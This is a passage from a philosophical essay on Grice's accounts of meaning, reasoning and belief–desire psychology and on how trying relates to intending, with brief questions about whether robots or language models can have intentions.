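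Being seen to act voluntarily is not enough for open communication either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, due to Dennis Stampe, in which an employee is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. When the employee gets a good hand, he gives a smile that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous one. He intends the boss to spot the difference and infer that he has a good hand. But he also wants the boss to think that he hoped the smile would pass as genuine. He hides this second intention, even though he wants the boss to know that the smile is voluntary. Grice preferred to deal with such cases by ruling out hidden intentions altogether.

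Bar-On's broader objection is that the later stages of the story give X and Y, who have no language, intentions about recognising each other's intentions. She finds such intentions as hard to explain as language itself. Donald Davidson thought that we cannot make sense of crediting someone with such detailed intentions unless we can interpret what they say. According to Strawson and Wiggins (2001), in *Herbert Paul Grice*, Grice called his account of how a communication system might emerge a myth, comparable to the social contract, so he was not offering it as history. Bar-On's objection applies to the later stages, since the voluntary groan requires at most that X wants Y to think something.

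### Reasoning as an activity

The three clauses assign the audience a reason, and in many of Grice's examples the audience has to do some reasoning. In lectures published after his death as *Aspects of Reason* (2001), he asked what reasoning is. One suggestion is that a person reasons by entertaining a series of thoughts, each of which follows from the ones before. Grice's counterexample is Jill, who thinks, "Jack broke his crown, but he is an Englishman; therefore, he will be brave." The conclusion doesn't follow from what she has thought. If someone asks her why, she may say that all the English are brave, or that they are brave when they have broken their crowns. But she may be putting that premise forward for the first time rather than reporting one she had in mind all along.

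According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice holds that reasoning exercises an ability to make reason-preserving transitions. A transition is reason-preserving if anyone who has reasons for the first thoughts must also have reasons for the last. Jill's transition can qualify because of what she is disposed to accept, even if she never formulated a belief about the English.

Grice also thought that people reason with an aim, typically to solve a problem. He imagines someone who reflects that she has two hands, that three more would make five, that doubling that would make ten, that taking away four would leave six, and that she would then have four more than she has now. The arithmetic is correct, and she presumably intends each step to follow. But she isn't trying to find anything out, and Grice doubts that we should happily call this reasoning. The same steps would look more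 like reasoning if the number of hands mattered to a puzzle she was working on.

In the same lectures he distinguishes "flat" from "variable" reason. Flat reason is the basic capacity that makes a creature a rational being, and a creature either has it or lacks it. Variable reason comes in degrees, since some people are more clear-headed or thorough than others, but even a poor reasoner has flat reason. In Section 1's terms, a person who sets out to calculate a bill and gets it slightly wrong has exercised her capacity to reason, though not to reason well.

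It is less clear whether a conclusion that simply occurs to someone is reasoned. Suppose a woman gives up on a crossword clue and the answer comes to her an hour later, while she is washing up. Its arrival was not something she did. The account based on abilities could still count the answer as reasoned if her understanding of the clue produced it and she can explain how it fits. Without the first condition, the account would also count a conclusion that someone reached through wishful thinking and justified afterwards. The account based on aims might also count the woman's answer as reasoned, because she had been trying to solve the clue, but it would have more trouble with an answer to a question she had never asked herself.

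The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts Jill with a driver who swerves instinctively when a child runs into the road. The driver could later give an excellent argument for swerving, but he did not reason at the time. If the child had been further away, the thought that he would hit her might have flashed through his mind and led him to swerve. That could have been reasoning, and it would also have been very quick, so speed does not distinguish the two cases.

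### Building creatures in imagination

Grice's address "Method in Philosophical Psychology" (1975) begins with the difficulty of defining belief by behaviour. One might say that a person believes something if she is disposed to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it were true. This definition already mentions wanting, and it is wrong as it stands, because she will act in ways that she believes would get her what she wants, and those beliefs may be mistaken. If we define wanting by behaviour, we likewise have to mention belief.

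Grice proposes treating "believe" and "want" as terms in a single theory that explains behaviour, rather than looking for a separate definition of each. We then explain what the terms mean by describing the part they play in the theory's laws. He illustrates this with a deliberately crude law, that anyone in a certain state hollers. On the version he prefers, to be in pain is to be in some state that makes whoever is in it holler. The definition doesn't specify the physical makeup of that state, which Grice thinks might well differ between two members of the same species.

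Grice suggests finding out which terms a theory needs by imagining a series of increasingly complex creatures and comparing them with real ones. He wanted to account for the continuity between simple creatures and humans without devising a separate psychology for each. The notes titled *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)* describe the main purpose as justifying psychological terms by showing what kind of creature would give them a meaning. A short series in his manner might go like this.

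The simplest creature sits on the bottom of a pond and closes on anything that touches it. An account of its muscles explains everything it does. The next creature swims towards the smell of food when its stomach is empty and stops when it is full. Saying that its empty stomach makes it swim explains this behaviour as well as saying that it wants food.

The third creature remembers where things are. It knows of a shallow pool with fish in it and a heron beside it. When it is hungry it goes to the pool, but when it has young with it, it goes only if it has seen the heron leave. Its behaviour depends on both its information and what it is after, so we have to keep track of both to predict what it will do. "Believe" and "want" therefore become useful at the same time, which also suggests why attempts to define either word alone were circular.

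Suppose a fourth creature has to store food for the winter. In September it settles on a hollow tree, and it keeps carrying nuts there even on mornings when another tree would be slightly more convenient. Its wants and beliefs on a given morning don't fully explain this, but an intention to fill the hollow tree does, so we have a reason to use the word "intend" when describing the creature. Michael Bratman has also used Grice's method.

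We never asked whether the creature set itself to do anything. We used "intend" because it helped to explain what the creature did, and this may conflict with a strict endeavour condition. Anyone who accepts that condition has to say what else we should look for in the fourth creature before using the word.

She could reply that carrying nuts to the tree day after day just is trying. Grice's favourite example of a psychological law, "He who wills the end wills the means", gives her some support. It means that someone who wills an end, and believes they must do something to reach it, also wills to do that thing. If they refuse, we have reason to doubt that they willed the end. In a theory built on laws like this, the word "want" would be of little use in describing a kind of creature that never acted on what it wanted. But Grice's laws hold only other things being equal, so a single paralysed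 member of an active species could be an exception and still want things.

Grice thought there were reasons besides explanation for describing others in psychological terms. He says a theory of behaviour would be deficient if it left out the interest that creatures take in each other's states because they care about each other. Someone sitting with the paralysed creature might have that interest even with no behaviour to predict.

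### Speech without reflection

The main objection to Grice's analysis of meaning is that ordinary talk does not seem to involve such elaborate intentions. A person who calls out that the coffee is ready doesn't seem to form an intention about how her listener will recognise her intention, and the listener just comes to the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article says that its own words simply occurred to its writers as they wrote.

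Grice anticipated this in 1957. He denied "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences" and agreed that speakers rarely formulate such intentions explicitly. He said we attribute them much as we attribute other intentions. We assume that people intend what their words normally convey, just as we assume that they intend the normal consequences of their actions. When there is doubt, we look at the context. For example, a man who shouts for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Even a conscious plan does not settle what someone intends, since a person may plan to throw a letter away and then absent-mindedly post it.

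This is convincing as an account of how we judge intentions. Grice argued, against J. L. Austin, that a remark can be odd and still true, so it may be true that the woman with the coffee intended her family to recognise her intention, even though it sounds odd to say so. Austin had noted that we seldom call ordinary actions voluntary or involuntary, and inferred that most of them are neither. Grice rejected this inference and treated the word "try" similarly. There is a further dispute about whether the same criteria justify attributing communicative intentions to a language model.

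The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out a later defence, on which the reasoning behind speech may take place below the level of belief, where the speaker cannot observe it. She can still evaluate her words afterwards, but the driver who swerved by instinct can also evaluate what he did, and he did not reason. The defence also raises a problem for anyone who wants to connect intention with endeavour, because the deeper the process lies, the harder it is to describe it as the speaker setting herself to do something. Still, she did call out on purpose, and she could have kept quiet.

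### What a reader must add

One could start to derive the endeavour condition from Grice's example of the groan. To mean something by a groan, X must be able to produce it on purpose, or at least to let it out when X could have held it in. So communicative intention depends on a capacity that X can exercise by trying. Extending this to intention in general would require an argument that other intentions depend on such capacities too. Grice does say that linguistic intentions are very like non-linguistic ones, but he is comparing the criteria by which we judge them, not the powers they require.

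Grice's passage about blushing supports her argument less than it appears to. It concerns the audience's control over its own response, so she would have to turn it into a claim about what the intending creature controls. She would also have to read "control" as the ability to do something by trying, but Grice applies the word to belief. Elsewhere he ties intending to do something to believing that one will do it, but that condition concerns the agent's beliefs, not its capacities.

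Grice's work on reasoning gives her a capacity that even someone who cannot move might exercise by trying. This fits the agent version but does not establish it. Even if some creatures reason with an aim, a creature may not need to do so in order to intend. To establish the agent version, she would have to go back to the imagined creatures and show that there is never a reason to apply "intend" to a creature before it can do something by trying. The winter storer might persuade her, but Grice expected any such series to turn out inadequate at some point when compared with real animals and people, and he said to go back and change the design when that happened.

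## What trying is and how it differs from intending

To test the endeavour condition, we need to know how trying and intending are related, and philosophers disagree about that.

Much of the debate goes back to a remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, "When I raise my arm I do not usually try to raise it." If a woman simply reached up for a book, it would sound odd to say that she tried to raise her arm, because that suggests she had a bad shoulder or some similar problem. Some philosophers conclude that people try to do something only when it is difficult or there is doubt about whether they will succeed. Kirk Ludwig's *Let me go and try* calls this the doubt-or-difficulty condition.

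If trying requires doubt or difficulty, it is hard to base intention on trying. A healthy woman faces neither when she raises her arm, so she could not exercise her capacity to raise it by trying. She cannot digest food by trying either, yet she controls her arm and not her digestion.

In "Prolegomena", the opening lecture of *Studies in the way of words*, Grice answers remarks like Wittgenstein's as he answers Austin, by arguing that a remark can be odd and still true. We expect people to tell us as much as we need to know. If someone knows that a woman opened a jar and says only that she tried to, he has said less than he could have, and his listener will assume that something went wrong. So "tried" suggests difficulty or failure but does not entail either. A speaker can withdraw the suggestion by saying, "She tried to open it, and it opened at once." An entailment cannot be withdrawn in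 this way, so it would be a contradiction to say that she opened the jar and it stayed shut.

### Whether every intentional act includes a trying

Grice's point removes an objection to saying that the woman tried to raise her arm, but it doesn't show that she did try. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby argue that she did.

O'Shaughnessy's argument brings in an observer. Suppose a physiotherapist wrongly believes that the woman's shoulder is still stiff. He does not know whether she will raise her arm, but he says she will at least try. She then raises it easily, and he seems to have been right that she would try. His mistaken belief did not affect what she did, so she would also have tried if he had been out of the room. We can imagine an observer like this for any intentional act.

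Ludwig is not fully convinced. Suppose he decides one Saturday to stay in bed for an extra half hour, and an acquaintance thinks he has a compulsion to be at work by eight. She might reasonably say that he is trying to stay in bed. But Ludwig finds it strange to add that she knows he is, and her statement could be reasonable without being true.

Hornsby's argument uses a patient whose arm is anaesthetised and who does not know that someone is holding it down. He sets out to raise it and, feeling nothing, thinks that he has. He did not raise his arm, but he surely tried to. He expected no difficulty and made no special effort, so as far as he could tell, this was like any other time he raised his arm. If he did what he usually does, up to the point where the arm failed to move, then he also tries when he raises his arm normally.

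The argument is strong against the view that a person who tries must expect some difficulty. It is weaker against the view that we use "tried" to mark an actual or possible failure. An arrow that misses may leave the bow exactly as one that hits does, but it doesn't follow that every hit includes a miss. Hornsby needs "tried" to pick out what the successful and unsuccessful cases have in common.

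Holguín and Lederman give a reason to think that people can try to do something even when they are certain they will succeed. People who know that they are able to raise an arm often also know that they would succeed if they tried. They could not know this if being certain of success made trying impossible.

Philosophers who agree with Hornsby may still have to allow exceptions. In one of Bratman's examples, a man runs a marathon in heirloom shoes, knowing that the race will almost certainly ruin them. He arguably ruins them intentionally, but he doesn't try to. Holguín and Lederman therefore limit the claim to what people do intentionally "in the primary way", which includes running the race but not ruining the shoes.

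Some philosophers go further and treat trying as a distinct event that occurs whenever someone acts. O'Shaughnessy called it the mental "pineal gland", after the organ where Descartes thought the mind acted on the body. Paul Pietroski holds that all actions are tryings and that tryings are mental events. On his view, the movement of the woman's arm results from her action and is not part of it.

### Trying as doing something with an intention

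Ludwig thinks nobody should look for such an event. On his account, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". She might have turned the knob or leaned on a panel. We use "tried" to relate what she did to her goal, without saying whether she reached it. Asking what trying is would then be like asking what "doing something" is, apart from the particular things people do.

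Part of his evidence is grammatical. We can talk about a man's violent opening of a door and count his openings of it, but we can't talk about his "violent trying to open the door" or count his "tryings" to open it. This suggests that "trying" doesn't name a kind of event, though we can't learn from English grammar whether something similar happens in everyone who acts.

He also points out that we describe attempts and intentions in similar ways. A police officer may be trying to intimidate a man who is talking back to him. If the man is a Harvard professor, it doesn't follow that the officer is trying to intimidate a Harvard professor, since he may not know who the man is. The same is true of what the officer intends. Ludwig can explain this easily, because on his account a statement about what someone is trying to do contains a statement about an intention.

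The account has more difficulty with people who try but seem to do nothing at all. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a man suddenly struck with palsy in a leg "frequently endeavours, at first" to move it. In Ludwig's example, a man sees a friend wiggle her ears and tries to wiggle his, but she tells him they didn't move. It is unclear what he did with the intention of wiggling them.

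One view is that a man who tries to wiggle his ears but doesn't move them has performed an inner act of will. Ludwig rejects this because he doesn't find in himself any intentions to perform acts of will. Also, if people can perform an act of will without first doing something else, they may be able to move an arm that way too. Ludwig's own view is that "do" covers more than actions. For example, "snoring" or "falling down" can answer the question "What was she doing?" The man did something in this broader sense because his intention to wiggle his ears began to operate.

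For Ludwig, buying a can of paint with the intention of painting a house is not yet trying to paint it. Trying starts only with steps that belong to the painting itself, such as moving paint from the can to the wall. Holguín and Lederman's permissive sense of "try" is wider and could include buying the paint.

### The circularity problem

If Ludwig is right, trying presupposes intention. The object version of the endeavour condition then means that a system can intend to open a jar only if it can do something with the intention of opening it. This rules out intentions that a system could never act on, but it doesn't help us find out whether a system has intentions.

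Suppose an engineer watches a robot grip the lid of a jar and wants to know whether it intends to open the jar. If she first tries to find out whether it is trying to, then on Ludwig's account she has to establish that it is gripping the lid with the intention of opening the jar, which is what she wanted to know. The agent version has the same problem. Anyone who says that AI systems can do nothing by trying is already saying that they never successfully do anything with the intention of doing it. If they then conclude that AI systems have no intentions, they have assumed most of their conclusion.

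One response is to explain intentional action in terms of trying. David Armstrong held that intentional actions are events that tryings cause in the right way, and Hornsby and Pietroski hold that an event is an action because it is a trying. But the engineer still cannot use these accounts to recognise a trying in the robot. Hornsby's example persuades us because we already assume that the patient means to raise his arm.

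David-Hillel Ruben offers another analysis, which does not treat tryings as events. On his view, "she tried to do it" means roughly that she would have done it intentionally if she had had enough skill and nothing had prevented her. This doesn't help the engineer either, because it uses the word "intentionally" to explain trying.

Holguín and Lederman suspect that neither trying nor intentional action can be analysed in terms of the other. If they are right, the engineer could look for direct evidence that the robot is trying without first settling what it intends. For example, she could check whether it changes its grip when the lid sticks and stops once the jar is open. The same behaviour might also be evidence that the robot has an intention, but this need not be a defect, because "try" and "intend" may be terms that we learn to apply together, as Grice thought "believe" and "want" were.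 The endeavour condition would then be a law connecting the two terms, and we would judge it by how well the whole theory explains what creatures do.

We could also distinguish the intention with which someone is acting now, which Ludwig's account ties to trying, from an intention for later, such as next week. One could then claim that a system can have intentions for later only if it can act with an intention now. That is a substantial claim, and Ludwig's definition neither establishes it nor makes it circular. The engineer would still need some other way to recognise an intention in action.

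The most direct reply to Ludwig is that people can try to do things they do not intend. The cases that seem to show this depend on what people believe about their chances of success.

### Hobbes and Chisholm on endeavour

Two philosophers gave "endeavour" a special sense that might seem to avoid the circle. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguishes vital motions, such as the pulse and digestion, from voluntary ones, such as walking and speaking. Only voluntary motions require us to imagine them first. Hobbes thinks imagination is itself a motion in the body, left over from what we have sensed. He uses "endeavour" for the small beginnings of motion inside the body that come before any visible action. He calls an endeavour towards whatever causes it a desire, and an endeavour away from something an aversion.

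A machine could have endeavours of this kind. A robot might send a current to its motors in response to a stored image of a doorway, and that current would be a small beginning of motion towards the doorway. Hobbes might not have objected, since he opens the book by comparing the heart to a spring and asking why we should not say that automata have an artificial life. But a beginning of motion is not always an attempt. When a person flinches at the thought of a wasp, her motion begins with something she imagined, but she isn't trying to do anything. So although Hobbes's definition of endeavour does not mention intention, it is too broad to be a test for trying.

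In the twentieth century, Roderick Chisholm used the word "endeavour" to describe how an action is related to its goal. His basic idea was that a person makes one thing happen in the endeavour to make another thing happen. For example, a man makes his finger move in the endeavour to make a light come on. The finger has to move, but the light need not come on. Chisholm did not define endeavour in other terms. His phrase "in the endeavour to" has much the same role as "with the intention of" in Ludwig's account, so the engineer still has the same question about the robot. The man with the motionless ears is also a difficulty for Chisholm, because he makes nothing happen except, perhaps, some event in his brain that he knows nothing about.

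### Being sure that one will

A person can try to do something while seriously doubting that she will succeed. In his lecture "Intention and Uncertainty", which the British Academy published in 1973, Grice argued that a person who intends to do something, in the strict sense, is sure that she will do it. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. His listener can fairly complain that he should have said he hoped to go, or that he intended to go if he could.

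Some later philosophers adopted a similar view, partly because it could explain why intentions should be consistent. If intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, then a person who intends to spend Friday evening in London and also to spend it in Rome has inconsistent beliefs, and we already understand why inconsistent beliefs are a problem.

A common objection to Grice's condition is that people intend to do difficult things. John Brunero describes a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but is not sure that he can. Defenders of the condition usually reply that the man intends only to try. Archer, in *Trying Cognitivism*, concedes that people don't normally talk this way. He compares philosophers' use of "intend" to biologists' use of "insect", which excludes spiders even though many people call spiders insects.

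Brunero's main complaint is that the reply does not explain why the man seems irrational if he does not intend to bend his knees. The man believes that he will lift the log only if he bends them. But he might think that he can try to lift it without bending them, since he did that last time and failed. If he intends only to try, it is hard to say what is wrong with his plan.

Archer answers by proposing that a person is trying to do something only if she does everything she believes is necessary and correctly believes is entirely up to her. The man knows he must bend his knees, and whether he does is up to him, so if he kept his legs straight, he would not be trying.

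This may be too demanding. Holguín and Lederman describe a wall with a weak section and a strong one. A man knows the wall will fall only if he pushes the weak section. To demonstrate this, he pushes the strong section as hard as he can. He seems to be trying to push the wall over, although he isn't doing what he knows is necessary to make it fall.

Donald Davidson argues against Grice with the example of a man writing on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, which copy his writing onto the pages below. He presses hard because he intends to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth is legible, and he may doubt it. If it is, he has made ten legible copies intentionally. A defender of Grice could say that the man intends only to make as many copies as he can. But he would press just as hard even if nine copies were no use to him.

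*Uncertainty and Intention (2023)* considers people who say that they will "probably" go to the store. It argues that we must reject at least one of two popular ideas: that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and that it involves being committed to doing it. Section 1 defined intention partly in terms of commitment, so if the argument is right, keeping that definition would mean giving up Grice's condition that intending involves belief.

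Grice's condition and the object version each rule out a case that the other allows, so neither could replace the other. The man with the log can pursue lifting it by endeavour, so he passes the object version, but he fails Grice's condition. A woman who has just eaten is sure that she will digest her lunch, so she passes Grice's condition, but she fails the object version if there is nothing she could do in pursuit of digesting it.

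### Two targets

In Michael Bratman's best-known example, from 1984, a woman plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game she guides a missile towards a target. The games are linked so that hitting either target stops both games, which means she cannot hit both. She knows this, and she wants to hit one of the targets.

She might play both games because doing so can give her a better chance of hitting one of the targets. Suppose she would have a 40% chance of success if she concentrated on a single target, but dividing her attention between both games cuts her chance of hitting each target to 30%. Since she can't hit both, we can add the chances together, so playing both games gives her a 60% chance of hitting one target or the other.

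On Grice's condition she does not intend to hit target 1, because with a 30% chance she can't be sure that she will. For the same reason, she does not intend to hit "one or the other", since her chance of doing that is only 60%. Bratman's argument needs only a weaker assumption, that someone who rationally intends each of two things could also rationally intend to do both. If she intended to hit target 1 and intended to hit target 2, she could combine these into a plan to hit both, which she knows is impossible. She also has no reason to intend one rather than the other. So if she is rational, she does not intend to hit target 1, and she does not intend to hit target 2.

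But Bratman thinks she is trying to hit each of them, since each target separately guides one of her hands. If she hits target 1, she hits it intentionally, because she wanted to and did it through skill. If he is right, people can try to do something, and do it intentionally, without intending to do it.

Ludwig thinks the player in Bratman's game is trying to hit one target or the other, rather than trying to hit each. To show that guiding a missile towards a target is not enough for trying to hit it, he changes the rules so that she wins only by hitting both. Her hands might move just as before, but if she then hit only target 1, she would not have succeeded in anything she was trying to do. He adds that trying to do two things one knows to be incompatible is as irrational as intending to do both.

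The changed rules do show that we can't tell what she is trying to do from how her hands move. Ludwig's claim about irrationality is easier to dispute. Holguín and Lederman describe a darts player who has learned that she hits the bullseye most often when she tries to miss it by aiming about a foot above it. When she needs a bullseye, they say, she can rationally try to hit it by trying to miss it. A critic could answer that she is trying only to throw at the higher point, so this example alone doesn't settle the matter.

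Bratman's player does not refute the object version. Each target is something she can try to hit, and the object version makes that necessary, but not sufficient, for intending to hit it. But if Bratman is right, showing that she was trying to hit target 1 would not establish that she intended to.

### Trying what one believes impossible

Bratman's player has some chance of hitting each target, but Holguín and Lederman argue that a person can try to do something even if she is certain she will fail. Their main example is a person who pushes against a brick wall for exercise, knowing that it will not move. They also mention mathematics. A 60° angle cannot be divided into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, but a teacher who knows this can still try to do it in front of a class, perhaps to see how close she can get.

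A common reply is that these people are only pretending to try. Holguín and Lederman imagine someone pushing against the wall to show a building company's shareholders how strong it is. If he were only pretending, the demonstration would be a fraud. If the wall fell over, it would be strange for him to say he had not been trying to push it over. He would be more likely to say he had tried only because he was sure it would stay up.

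Some things also seem impossible even to try. If someone asks a man to lift a rock while keeping still, he may say that he doesn't know how to try. Holguín and Lederman think he just hasn't thought of a way. If the person asks him to lift it with his mind, he can make an attempt, though it won't work, by staring at the rock, screwing up his face and imagining it rising.

If they are right, the object version rules out much less than it seemed. The woman who has eaten her lunch might stare at her stomach and will it to work. If that counts as trying to digest, she can pursue digestion by endeavour, though hopelessly. A defender of the object version could require endeavours that have some prospect of success, but would then have to say whether someone can intend to do the impossible without knowing that it is impossible, as people did when they set out to trisect angles before anyone had proved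 it impossible. Aristotle avoided this difficulty by requiring only that what we choose seem achievable to us.

### Trying without intending to succeed

The person pushing on the brick wall in Holguín and Lederman's example does not intend to knock it down, and he may not even want to. If there are people behind it, he may be willing to push only because he is sure that it will hold. In their second case, success is possible. A woman is playing chess against a friend, a much better player who has a 99% chance of winning. The friend would be devastated to lose, but equally devastated to find that the woman was not trying her hardest, and the friend would notice. So the woman tries her hardest to win, though Holguín and Lederman say that she neither wants nor intends to.

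Holguín and Lederman explain these cases by separating reasons for trying to do something from reasons for doing it. Usually people try because they want to succeed, and then they also intend to succeed. But adults can also think about what trying will achieve whether or not they succeed. Holguín and Lederman suspect that this takes some sophistication, and that in much of the animal kingdom trying is a reliable sign of intention.

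Ludwig agrees that people can try to do what they believe to be impossible, but he thinks that they then intend to do it too. Suppose someone offers a runner a million euros to try to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not she succeeds, and she believes she can't do it. If trying requires intending, as Ludwig thinks, the money gives her a reason to intend to run that fast. It would sound odd for her to say that she intends to, but Ludwig follows Grice in explaining this by what her listeners would infer. People seldom say that they intend to do something unless they think they have a reasonable chance of succeeding, so her listeners would wrongly infer that she thinks she has one.

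The disagreement is partly about how much of a person's behavior an intention has to govern. During the game, the chess player behaves just like someone who intends to win. She looks for strong moves, and if her friend leaves a queen undefended, she takes it. But someone who intended to win might also study her friend's past games or suggest playing late in the evening, when her friend is tired, and the chess player would do neither. Ludwig can say that she intends to win if an intention need only govern her moves during the game. If intending to win requires a commitment to the result, as Bratman's approach suggests, Holguín and Lederman seem right that she lacks that intention.

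### Trying to try

Holguín and Lederman's main thesis is that trying to do something just is trying to try to do it. Suppose someone asks a man whether he tried to lift a rock with his mind, and he says, "No, but I tried to try." It is hard to imagine what he could have done to try to try without also trying. If he screwed up his face, he was trying to lift the rock. Conversely, a person advised to try to try something impossible can follow that advice simply by trying it.

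Ludwig finds "trying to try" odd, and his account explains why. The first steps towards doing something with the intention of opening a door are just first steps towards opening it. He therefore agrees that trying to try to open the door is not an attempt separate from trying to open it, which could succeed or fail on its own.

Holguín and Lederman consider an objection from yoga. An instructor tells a student not to try to breathe from the diaphragm but to let it happen naturally. The student breathes from the diaphragm with conscious effort. Because he is trying to follow the instruction, he seems to try to breathe this way without trying to try. They reply that he does not *consciously* try to try, but that people often try without thinking about it, as musicians do when they try to play in tune.

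Their thesis rules out trying to try and failing, but it does not imply that people can always try. Somebody might have a device in her brain that would kill her just before she tried to raise her arm. Nobody can try to prove that a particular number is prime if it has more digits than there are atoms in the universe, because nobody could get the number in mind.

This affects both versions of the endeavour condition. Under the object version, the act may itself be a trying, such as trying to open a jar. Anything that tries to open a jar thereby tries to try to open it, so it automatically satisfies the condition. Nobody could therefore use the object version to show that a system only seems to be trying, on the grounds that it cannot try to try.

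A being that tried many things and always failed seemed to be a counterexample to the agent version. But if Holguín and Lederman are right, this being succeeds at one thing whenever it tries, namely trying. If trying counts as one of its capacities, it meets the agent version's requirement after all. However, everything that tries would then meet the requirement, so the agent version would be informative only about whether something could intend without trying. A defender could avoid this by excluding trying from the list of capacities, but then the unsuccessful being would be a counterexample again.

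### Intending what one cannot even try to do

An example that Ludwig takes from the linguist Yael Sharvit raises a different problem for the object version. We can say that Jack intended to start a car but there was no car to start. It is much odder to say that Jack tried to start a car but there was no car to start. Yet we can say that he tried to find the Fountain of Youth, which doesn't exist.

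Ludwig suggests that whether someone is trying may depend partly on the world, and not only on what they think they are doing. People can try to find something that does not exist, for example by searching archives and questioning travellers. But perhaps nothing counts as trying to start a car when there is no car. Suppose Jack intends to start his car from the kitchen with a remote control, but somebody towed the car away and crushed it overnight. If Ludwig's suggestion is right, Jack cannot even try to start it, although he intends to. The object version would then be false as it stands.

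Ludwig leaves open whether trying depends on the world in this way. One could say that Jack did try when he pressed the button, and that the sentence about him sounds odd for some other reason. Or one could revise the object version along Aristotle's lines, so that Jack only has to think he can pursue starting the car. The example would then no longer count against the object version, but the condition would concern what Jack believes he can do, and a system could meet it with a false belief about its own abilities.

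## Things that cannot be done by trying to do them

Some things cannot be done just by trying, even when nothing has gone wrong. A person cannot believe that it is raining, or be spontaneous, simply by trying to, although she may well do both without trying. The obstacles differ from case to case, and practice removes only some of them. Jack's case is different, because he cannot start his car only because somebody has crushed it, and ordinarily he could.

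### Looking and seeing

Some verbs name a success rather than an activity. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasts treating a patient with healing him, hunting for a thimble with finding it, and looking with seeing. A doctor who treats a patient heals him only if the patient gets well. A woman who searches a hedge sees a nest only if there is a nest there.

Ryle tests the difference with adverbs. "Slowly", "carefully" and "haphazardly" can describe how the woman scans the hedge, but not how she sees the nest. A marksman can aim in vain but cannot hit the target in vain. Success can also come by luck or without effort. People find things they were not searching for, and the first thrust of a spade may turn up treasure.

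When the woman looks and sees, she is doing one thing, looking, with a certain result, whereas if she walked and hummed she would be doing two. Ryle thinks philosophers who expected to find a further act of seeing were bound to find it mysterious. Someone who spots a hawk never notices a separate act of seeing it.

This explains why there is no activity of seeing for her to undertake, but it doesn't show that she can't try to see. "Win" and "cure" are also success verbs, and people try to win races by running and to cure patients by giving treatment. McGinn denies that anyone can try to see something "just like that", but by that standard a runner can't try to win just like that either, since all she can do is run faster. Ryle also classes "recall" with "see", yet McGinn thinks people can try to recall but can't try to see, so that difference can't come from the kind of verb.

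The idea that we cannot see or remember something by trying may come from the examples we have in mind. If a hawk is in plain view and a woman's eyes are open, she sees it without doing anything more. If the hawk is a speck against a cloud, she can shade her eyes and follow a friend's pointing finger, and it would be natural to say that she is trying to see it. Similarly, she remembers her own name without effort, but she might search for her first teacher's name for several minutes.

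### Believing at will

Evidence constrains belief in a way it does not constrain looking. The philosopher Richard Feldman pointed out that someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office can flip the switch. Hieronymi (2009) reports this example in *Believing at Will* and notes that everyone agrees people can bring themselves to believe things by taking steps like this. The dispute is about whether anyone could come to believe something without taking such steps.

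Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that nobody could. He compared believing with blushing. A man can make himself blush by thinking of an embarrassing scene, but he probably can't blush in the way that he can hold his breath. Williams thought this was an accident of human make-up, and that our inability to believe at will was not. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
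2. If a woman could acquire beliefs at will, she could acquire one whether or not it was true.
3. Afterwards she could not regard it as a belief of hers while knowing that she had acquired it at will.
4. So she could not know, of any belief she held, that she had acquired it at will.
5. But if she had this ability she would have to know that she had it, and she could not know this if every use of it were hidden from her.
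6. So she cannot acquire beliefs at will.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument. He imagines a community called Credam, whose members can acquire a belief because they see some advantage in having it, but only if they already thought there was some evidence for it. A Credamite who acquires a belief this way forgets at once how he got it. If a friend later tells him, he either refuses to believe the friend or, usually, loses the belief and then remembers how he got it. This undermines step 5, because each Credamite knows from past cases that he has the ability, although he never recognizes a belief as acquired this way while he still holds it on that basis.

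The lecture handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) compares believing at will with forgetting. People know that they forget things, but nobody can know that she has forgotten a particular fact while it is still forgotten. The handout suggests that Williams could reply that forgetting isn't an action, and that people know what they can do from having done it. This reply doesn't help against Credam, whose members remember having believed something at will once the belief has gone.

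Bennett adds that the argument would prove too much. Suppose a man pays a hypnotist to make him believe that his failing business is sound. He could hardly keep the belief while remembering how he came by it, so the argument seems to rule this out too. But Williams himself thought people could acquire beliefs through hypnosis, though he objected to it morally.

Williams also argued that beliefs must have a regular connection with what people perceive, and that a state produced at will would lack this connection. Bennett replies that most beliefs must come from the senses for the word "belief" to be useful, but that a few could come from elsewhere. He remains convinced that believing at will is impossible but cannot say why.

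Hieronymi thinks the Credamites don't believe at will. They make themselves believe, as the woman with the light switch does, but without any intermediate steps. Removing the steps makes this easier but no more voluntary, just as someone who could make soup merely by deciding that there should be soup would cook faster than other people but no more voluntarily. Believing at will would require the believing to be an intentional action, and she argues that no belief could be one.

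Her reason is that we ask different questions about beliefs and actions. If a woman believes that the butler did it, we can ask her for reasons to think that he did, and if she raises her arm, we can ask what the point of raising it is. "Somebody offered me £100" is a good answer to the second question but doesn't answer the first.

This explanation is better than Williams's, because it doesn't depend on what anyone remembers. But it still leaves the Credamites able to acquire a belief just by trying to, even if Hieronymi is right that they never believe at will. We can do that only by indirect means, such as using the light switch. Bennett himself doubts that people like the Credamites could exist.

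### Being spontaneous

Sometimes trying to do something gets in the way of doing it. Suppose a man decides to be spontaneous at a party. He listens to his own remarks to check whether they sound natural, and this makes him stiff. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls spontaneity a state that is "essentially a by-product", meaning that it comes about only as a side effect of doing something for another reason.

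Elster claims only that nobody can bring such a state about both on purpose and by a method that works as planned. Trying can still precede the state. The man might give up, spill his drink, laugh and be spontaneous for the rest of the evening, but this would be a fluke.

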